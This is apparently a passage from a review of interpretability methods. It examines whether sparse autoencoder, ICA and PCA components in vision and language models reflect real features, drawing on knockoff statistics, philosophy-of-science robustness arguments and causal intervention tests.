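Learning the atoms may also improve components in ways that these scores miss. Benson and colleagues took SAE components that respond to woody vegetation and measured the share of each component's 2,000 most active image patches that lay in one type of climate. For tropical, dry and northern climates, the best components with random atoms reached 99%, 98% and 99%, slightly more than the best trained ones. But on a map, the random-atom component for dry savanna was active only in the Sahel and missed southern Africa, South America and Australia. The trained components covered much more of each region and varied more within a patch. This suggests that training helped, although the researchers judged coverage by eye and chose the trained examples by hand.

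A practical test gave less support to the learned atoms. The researchers trained a simple model to predict tree height in one area and applied it elsewhere. They then measured each new place's distance from the training data, expecting larger errors at greater distances. For AlphaEarth, distances in the SAE's codes ranked the errors better than distances in the original embedding in 77 of 88 tests, but an untrained random sparse code gave the same improvement. For Tessera, the random code gave only about a third of the SAE's improvement, so the learned atoms did help there.

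The components that contribute most to an SAE may also resemble directions that PCA already finds. In the Matryoshka SAE for AlphaEarth, six components accounted for 40% of the total squared codes. For five of the six leading principal components, the closest of all 1,024 atoms was one of these six, with an absolute cosine between 0.51 and 0.79. The best match among 1,024 random atoms would be about 0.41. For the first three principal components, the matched SAE codes also correlated with the PCA codes at 0.69 to 0.83.

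Benson and colleagues describe these SAE components as discretised versions of principal components. Because the SAE's codes are almost all non-negative, each component covers only one end of a principal component. The northern-forest component, for example, covers one end of the first principal component. The two methods probably find similar directions because both minimise squared reconstruction error, which favours high-variance directions. In AlphaEarth, most of the variance is between distant places, so the main SAE components largely indicate where a place is.

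"Discretised" somewhat overstates the match, since even a cosine of 0.79 leaves 38% of an atom's squared length outside the principal component. The Matryoshka loss may also have strengthened the effect, because it requires the first 205 atoms to reconstruct the embedding on their own. Repeating the comparison with the BatchTopK SAE and with a language model would be useful.

### Controlling false discoveries

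Random baselines show what a method can achieve without learning atoms or without a trained network. Testing thousands of components also risks finding associations by chance. If a researcher tested 32,000 meaningless components for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 would pass the test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each variable with an artificial copy.

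Enkhbayar applied the method to a public SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. From 32,768 latents, the analysis kept the 512 with the highest average activity. It then had four steps:

1. For each latent, generate a knockoff, an artificial list of codes that has the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about sentiment.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 lists, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
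3. For each latent j, calculate W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is the weight of the latent and β̃_j the weight of its knockoff.
4. Select the latents whose W_j is at least τ, the smallest value for which (1 + number of latents with W_j ≤ −τ) / (number with W_j ≥ τ) is at most 0.1.

If a latent has no link with sentiment beyond what the other latents explain, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure selected 129 latents at a threshold of τ = 0.158, so at most 11 had a W of −0.158 or lower. On average over repeated experiments, no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

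This guarantee requires knockoffs that reproduce the distribution of the codes. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE codes are often exactly zero and otherwise positive. The approximation may be poor, so the true false discovery rate could exceed 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents contain real information about the task and that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but the second claim does not follow. A latent for verb tense could be a good feature and have no connection with sentiment. The procedure could also reject a latent that carries information about sentiment if another latent carries the same information. The selected latents had W values about five times as large as the absolute values for the rejected ones, but this is weak evidence of a clear division because the procedure selected latents by W.

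Selection also does not show that a latent detects sentiment specifically. Seven of the ten latents with the highest W were active on more than half of the sentences, so they may represent something general that happens to vary with sentiment. Knockoffs also cannot distinguish a feature of the network from a product of the method. The latents of an SAE with random atoms could pass the same test, since its encoder can also learn codes that carry information about sentiment. Applying the procedure to such an SAE, and to ICA components from the same layer, would show how many associations depend on learned SAE atoms.

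## What agreement and disagreement say about whether features are real

If an SAE and ICA return the same atom, it is tempting to conclude that the network has a feature there. Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning a robustness argument. Applied to decompositions, it goes as follows:

1. The methods go wrong in different ways.
2. They return the same component.
3. Methods that go wrong in different ways would be unlikely to return the same component if the network had no such feature.
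4. The network therefore probably has the feature.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) accepts that different methods may bring out different aspects of a model, but argues that faithful and robust explanations should still share some findings.

### The argument in other sciences

The classic example is Jean Perrin's 1913 argument that atoms exist. Perrin had thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and their results agreed. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) attributes the value of such agreement to the protection it gives against "error scenarios", in which a faulty assumption leads to a wrong conclusion.

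*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes the practice in general terms. Researchers use several independent ways of detecting something, look for what stays the same across them, work out how far the agreement extends and explain where it fails. If each of m methods is wrong with probability p₀ and their errors are independent, all of them are wrong with probability p₀ᵐ. For three methods that are each wrong 30% of the time, this is 2.7%.

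Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly assume that their methods are independent. Suppose the three methods share an assumption that fails 20% of the time, and all three are wrong whenever it fails. If each is still wrong 30% of the time overall, the probability that all three are wrong is just over 20%. Adding more methods that share the assumption cannot bring that probability below 20%.

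*Microscopes*, a chapter of Hacking's 1983 book, gives an example of two methods that are easy to accept as independent. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. To check whether the microscope was producing the dots, biologists fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with lettered squares and looked at the same squares with both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement. The biologist who ran the comparison had expected to show that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern.

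Dictionary learning, ICA and NMF are usually applied to the same matrix of recorded activations, so their results are not fully independent. If an odd sample of text or a few activation vectors with very large norms create a strong pattern in that matrix, all three methods can find it.

Robustness arguments based on computer models have a similar weakness. *Robustness Analysis* (2006) defends them against Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, who objected that agreement between models is a nonempirical form of confirmation. Part of this objection does not apply to decompositions, because they use real activations, but running a second method on the same matrix adds no new observations. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models cannot have the kind of probabilistic independence that one prominent defence of these arguments requires. *Validating the Universe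 in a Box* (2020) argues that cosmological simulations may agree because their numerical errors happen to balance, and that this is hard to rule out when nobody can follow the whole calculation.

Researchers can also produce agreement through their own choices. Soler, in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012), examined the discovery of weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction. At one stage of the analysis, the results of three lines of argument were not identical, and the physicists had to redescribe and adjust them before they counted as agreeing. Researchers who compare decompositions make similar judgements about preprocessing, dictionary size and the threshold for a match. If they adjust these until two methods agree, the agreement is weaker evidence that the features are real.

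### How far agreement should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the methods' shared errors. Let p be the probability, before any comparison, that an SAE component corresponds to a real feature. Let a be the probability that ICA also returns the component if the feature is real, and f the probability that it does so if the component is an artefact. After a match, the probability that the feature is real is

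pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The table uses p = 0.5 throughout.

| a | f | Probability after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

In the top row, artefacts rarely match, so agreement is strong evidence that a component is a real feature. In the middle row, half of all artefacts match, so agreement raises that probability only to 0.62. It would take five independent matches of this kind to pass the top row's 0.89. Yet more components match in the middle row (65%) than in the top row (45%). A high rate of agreement between two methods is therefore not enough to show that they have found real features.

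Accidental matches add almost nothing to f, because two unrelated errors would almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. When artefacts do match, they nearly always have a common cause, such as a pattern in the data that both methods favour. The worked example with two neurons is an extreme case, in which all the methods agreed on the same wrong pair of atoms.

The bottom row is closer to ICA's situation in a language model. If the layer has many thousands of features, ICA's small dictionary must miss most of them, so a mismatch lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.47.

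### Which rival explanations a match removes

The methods share some assumptions, but their agreement can still be useful. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that scientists need a new method that can rule out a rival explanation, and that the methods do not usually have to be independent.

The example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Robert Brown first saw it in pollen from one plant and suspected that the pollen's unusual shape caused it. Pollen from other plants moved in the same way, which ruled this out. Powdered minerals moved too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were nearly identical and shared most of their possible faults, but each was still valuable because it changed the one thing that a rival explanation depended on.

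By this standard, a match between an SAE and ICA rules out several rival explanations. The component is unlikely to be an accident of the SAE's random seed, because ICA did not use that seed. It also does not depend on non-negative codes or an overcomplete dictionary, since ICA has neither. But the match does not rule out a heavy-tailed pattern that the network never uses, because both methods would return such a pattern. Retraining the SAE with another seed rules out even fewer rival explanations.

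Schupbach also shows that when the favoured explanation and a rival cannot both be true, the support gained from a new test depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Suppose a match between methods has a 50% chance of reflecting a real feature, a 30% chance of reflecting only a shared preference for heavy tails and a 20% chance of some other cause. If a test eliminates the heavy-tail explanation, and the other two predict its result equally well, the chance that the feature is real rises from 50% to 71%. If the heavy-tail explanation had started with only a 5% chance, the same test would raise the chance of a real feature from 50% to 53%. Researchers should therefore test the most plausible rival first, rather than add whichever method is easiest to run.

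Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions how far this account can justify robustness arguments that rest on models. One practical difficulty for decompositions is that switching from an SAE to ICA changes many things at once, whereas Brown's experiments changed one, so a failed match is hard to explain.

### What a match may reflect

A match between two decompositions could reflect the network's computation, the statistics of the input text or a bias toward sparse directions that both methods share, and each of these explanations has its own control experiment.

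| Possible source of the match | Control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The network's computation | Remove the matched component and a random direction of equal variance | Only the component has a specific effect on the output |
| Statistics of the text | Run both methods on an untrained network that receives the same text | The two methods again return components with the same codes |
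| A preference for sparse directions | Add a sparse signal to the recorded activations | Both methods return the added signal |

Both methods may find the same component because of text statistics. If they find a component for the word "after" in both a trained and an untrained network, its existence does not depend on anything the network has learned. The two networks have different coordinates, so researchers would have to compare codes instead of atoms. Stability between runs is a useful guide here because it can reveal problems that a good label would not. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still score highly on automatic labelling, even though almost none of their components recurred between runs.

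A milder control is to fit ICA to a model's word vectors, which contain no context. Liu and Han did this for all three of their models. In Qwen 3.5 2B Base, the vectors for "king" and "queen" shared a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also had strong components for women and the letter Q, while "king" had one for the letter K. The word vectors have as many dimensions as the residual stream, so one could check whether each matched residual-stream component also appears among the word-vector components. Those that do may only identify the current word. But the model learned its word vectors in training, so this control removes the effect of context but not of training.

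The text and the network can both help explain why different methods recover the same component. A language model is trained to predict text, and representing patterns in the text helps it do that. If a component also appears in an untrained network, the match between methods is not evidence that the component was learned, but the trained network may still use it.

Researchers could add an artificial sparse signal to the activations along a random direction after the network has run. The network cannot have used this signal, so any component that captures it is an artefact. By varying how rare and how strong the signal is, they could estimate f, the probability that an artefact matches across methods, for different kinds of artefact. A third method without a preference for sparse codes would help them judge individual matches. Plain semi-NMF is a candidate, although its codes often contain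 zeros.

Adding a known signal resembles another of Hacking's arguments, which concerns lettered grids. Manufacturers make these by drawing a large grid in ink and shrinking it photographically, so microscopists know what they should see. Many kinds of microscope show the correct letters, which is evidence that the instruments work at that scale. Interpretability has few objects whose structure is known in advance. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether the components that people label are the true ones, and suggest studying brains and networks as they solve puzzles and play games. The rules of a game limit which algorithms could solve it, so researchers would have a better idea of what to look for. A network may still solve even a simple puzzle in an unexpected way.

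### What a mismatch may reflect

In microscopy, disagreement between methods has sometimes settled whether a structure is real. Schupbach describes the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that early electron micrographs showed inside bacteria. Biologists found no mesosomes when they prepared their samples differently, and concluded that the original preparation had created them. This worked because the other preparations should have shown mesosomes if they were real. With decomposition methods, there is often no reason to expect that a second method would find a real feature, and a mismatch can be interpreted in at least five ways.

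| Reading | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Bad fit | A method disagrees with itself from a new starting point, and the match improves with more data or better convergence |
| Different levels of detail | One component corresponds to several in the other dictionary, and the match improves when the dictionaries are the same size |
| Different bases for one subspace | Small groups of atoms span nearly the same subspace, although the single atoms differ |
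| Violated assumption | Each method agrees with itself, and the match improves on inputs that satisfy the assumption |
| No feature | The other readings fail, and removing the component affects the output no more than removing a random direction of equal variance |

It makes sense to check for a bad fit first, because an unreliable fit can produce the same disagreements as any of the other causes. Liu and Han's comparison of ICA with public SAEs cannot yet pass this check, because nobody has measured how consistently ICA finds the same features when it is refitted on those models.

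A difference in level of detail is easy to confuse with a difference in basis, because in both cases one atom is a combination of several others. Comparing the codes can distinguish them. Suppose ICA has one component for finance and an SAE has three, for banks, loans and taxes. If the difference is in level of detail, each SAE component depends on that one ICA component, and the three are mostly active on different words. If the methods have chosen different bases, each SAE component depends on several ICA components, and vice versa.

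Researchers can test for a violated assumption by changing the inputs. If mentions of France and of the French language usually occur together, ICA's assumption of independence fails. A sample with equal numbers of texts that mention both, only the country, only the language, or neither would remove the correlation. If the methods agree on this sample, their original disagreement came from the assumption. But this isn't always possible. The word "short" always starts with S, so the features for the word and the letter will depend on each other unless the sample leaves out one of them.

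The absence of a feature is the hardest conclusion to establish. A network may have another way to produce the same output, so removing a real feature may change very little. Several tests that find no effect on inputs where the component is strongly active would be better evidence than one average over ordinary text.

### True features that methods should converge on

Many researchers hope that a network has one correct set of features and that good methods will converge on it. Song and colleagues make the best case for this view. Under certain conditions, sparse dictionary learning has only one solution. In their synthetic data with as many atoms as features, agreement between runs rose as the runs matched the true atoms more closely, so agreement could be used to estimate accuracy when the true atoms are unknown. On a language model, their most frequently active components recurred almost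 exactly across runs. Runs whose atoms matched better also had components with more similar explanations.

This view also explains why many components recur between runs on a trained GPT-2 but few do on an untrained one. That difference would be surprising if components were mostly artifacts of the method.

One objection is that this view requires features to recur, but recurrence alone does not establish it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that claims to have recovered a network's true algorithm require identifiability, meaning that the evidence must single out that algorithm. Language models probably violate the conditions under which known theorems guarantee identifiability. Song and colleagues also found in synthetic data that when the dictionary is the wrong size, agreement between runs no longer indicates how well they recover the true features. They describe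 a recurring component as probably a stable abstraction learned from the data distribution, which is a weaker claim than saying that the network uses it in its computation.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* separates the question of whether different methods converge on equivalent components from the question of whether any of them recovers the true factors. The first is easier to answer, and can be worth answering without assuming that true factors exist.

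### Useful decompositions with none privileged

Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, conclude from the differences between runs that an SAE's components should be treated as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not as a complete list of what the model uses. In their view, researchers divide activation space into categories that they can divide further, and no level of detail is the correct one. The best evidence for this view is that many components found in only one run are easy to interpret. Larger dictionaries also disagree more between runs, whereas they should agree more if there were one true set to find.

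If this is right, some goals of interpretability have to change. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing every feature in a model to check that it will never lie. Without a complete list, failing to find a component for lying would not show that the model cannot lie.

One objection is that usefulness needs an explanation. If a component predicts or changes a network's behaviour on new inputs, it must correspond at least roughly to something in the network, and some decompositions do this better than others. Song and colleagues add the practical objection that if every run gives different components, researchers have to interpret them afresh each time, and nobody else can check the result. Current components also do not always work well as tools. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites cases in which SAE components failed to transfer to new kinds of data or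 to steer a model reliably.

Both objections show that some decompositions are worse than others, which Paulo and Belrose could accept, but neither shows that there is a single correct decomposition.

### Subspaces as the real unit

A third possibility is that the network represents a region of several dimensions, and that the individual atoms within it are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that components which rarely recur still tend to lie in subspaces that recur. On this view, no one set of atoms is uniquely right, just as any pair of perpendicular axes on a map can describe the same locations. This would also explain how methods can disagree on nearly every atom in a region and still reconstruct it equally well.

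But a recurring subspace does not show that the subspace itself is the feature, rather than single directions within it. In the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the features in the shared plane were real directions, because the researchers had generated the data from them. The SAEs' failure to identify them was therefore a limit of the method. The researchers later recovered some of these directions by taking examples with exactly one active unstable component and clustering what remained of the activation. Their result is as consistent with single directions that are hard to find as with a subspace that has no preferred directions.

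How a network uses a subspace could show whether its features are individual directions or the subspace as a whole. If later layers respond to every direction in the subspace in the same way, apart from a rotation, no atom is special. If separate neurons respond to particular directions, those directions are better candidates for features. The answer may also differ between parts of a model. About half of the SAE components in GPT-2 recur as single atoms, which a theory of directions explains but a theory that recognises only subspaces would leave out.

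### Is causal use a better test?

Agreement between methods depends only on activations, so it cannot show what the network does with them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many interpretability claims are about interventions, such as the claim that a component carries out a certain step. Testing such a claim requires changing the component.

Causal evidence can distinguish between networks that produce identical activations in the layer being decomposed. In the worked example, a network with features a and b, where b never occurs alone, gave the same activations as one with features a and a + b, which never occur together. A neuron in a later layer that detects a would respond with 1 to the activation a in both networks. To the activation a + b, it would respond with 1 in the first network, because a is present, and with 0 in the second, because a + b is a separate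 feature. No decomposition of the earlier layer could reveal this difference, however many methods agreed.

A crude causal test is too easy to pass. Later layers read from most directions in the residual stream, so changing almost any component has some effect. Even changing a component that blends "cat" and "car" can have an effect that makes sense, and a researcher who expected a cat feature would conclude that the component represents cats.

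A test on well-chosen inputs would expose the blend. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0), the direction for "car" is (0, 1), and a later layer reads the two coordinates separately. For an input with a cat and no car, the activation is (1, 0). Removing the blend (0.71, 0.71) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which halves the reading for "cat" and changes the reading for "car" from 0 to −0.5. Removing the true "cat" atom would leave the reading for "car" unchanged. A good causal test therefore checks for unintended changes as well as the expected one.

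Even careful causal tests may not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers kept only the circuits (accounts of how parts of a network produce its output) that were both faithful and minimal, and many incompatible ones remained. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so no criterion that respects the symmetry can favour either. Interventions can also push activations into states that never occur in normal use, where the network's response may reveal little about how it usually works.

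Causal tests are better evidence of whether a network uses a feature than agreement between methods is. The evidence is stronger for a component that only one method finds but that has a specific, predictable effect on new inputs than for one that three methods find but whose removal changes nothing. Agreement is more useful for showing that a result does not depend on one method's constraints. Researchers can combine the two by checking whether removing an ICA component and removing its SAE match change the output in the same way, as Li did for pairs of SAEs.
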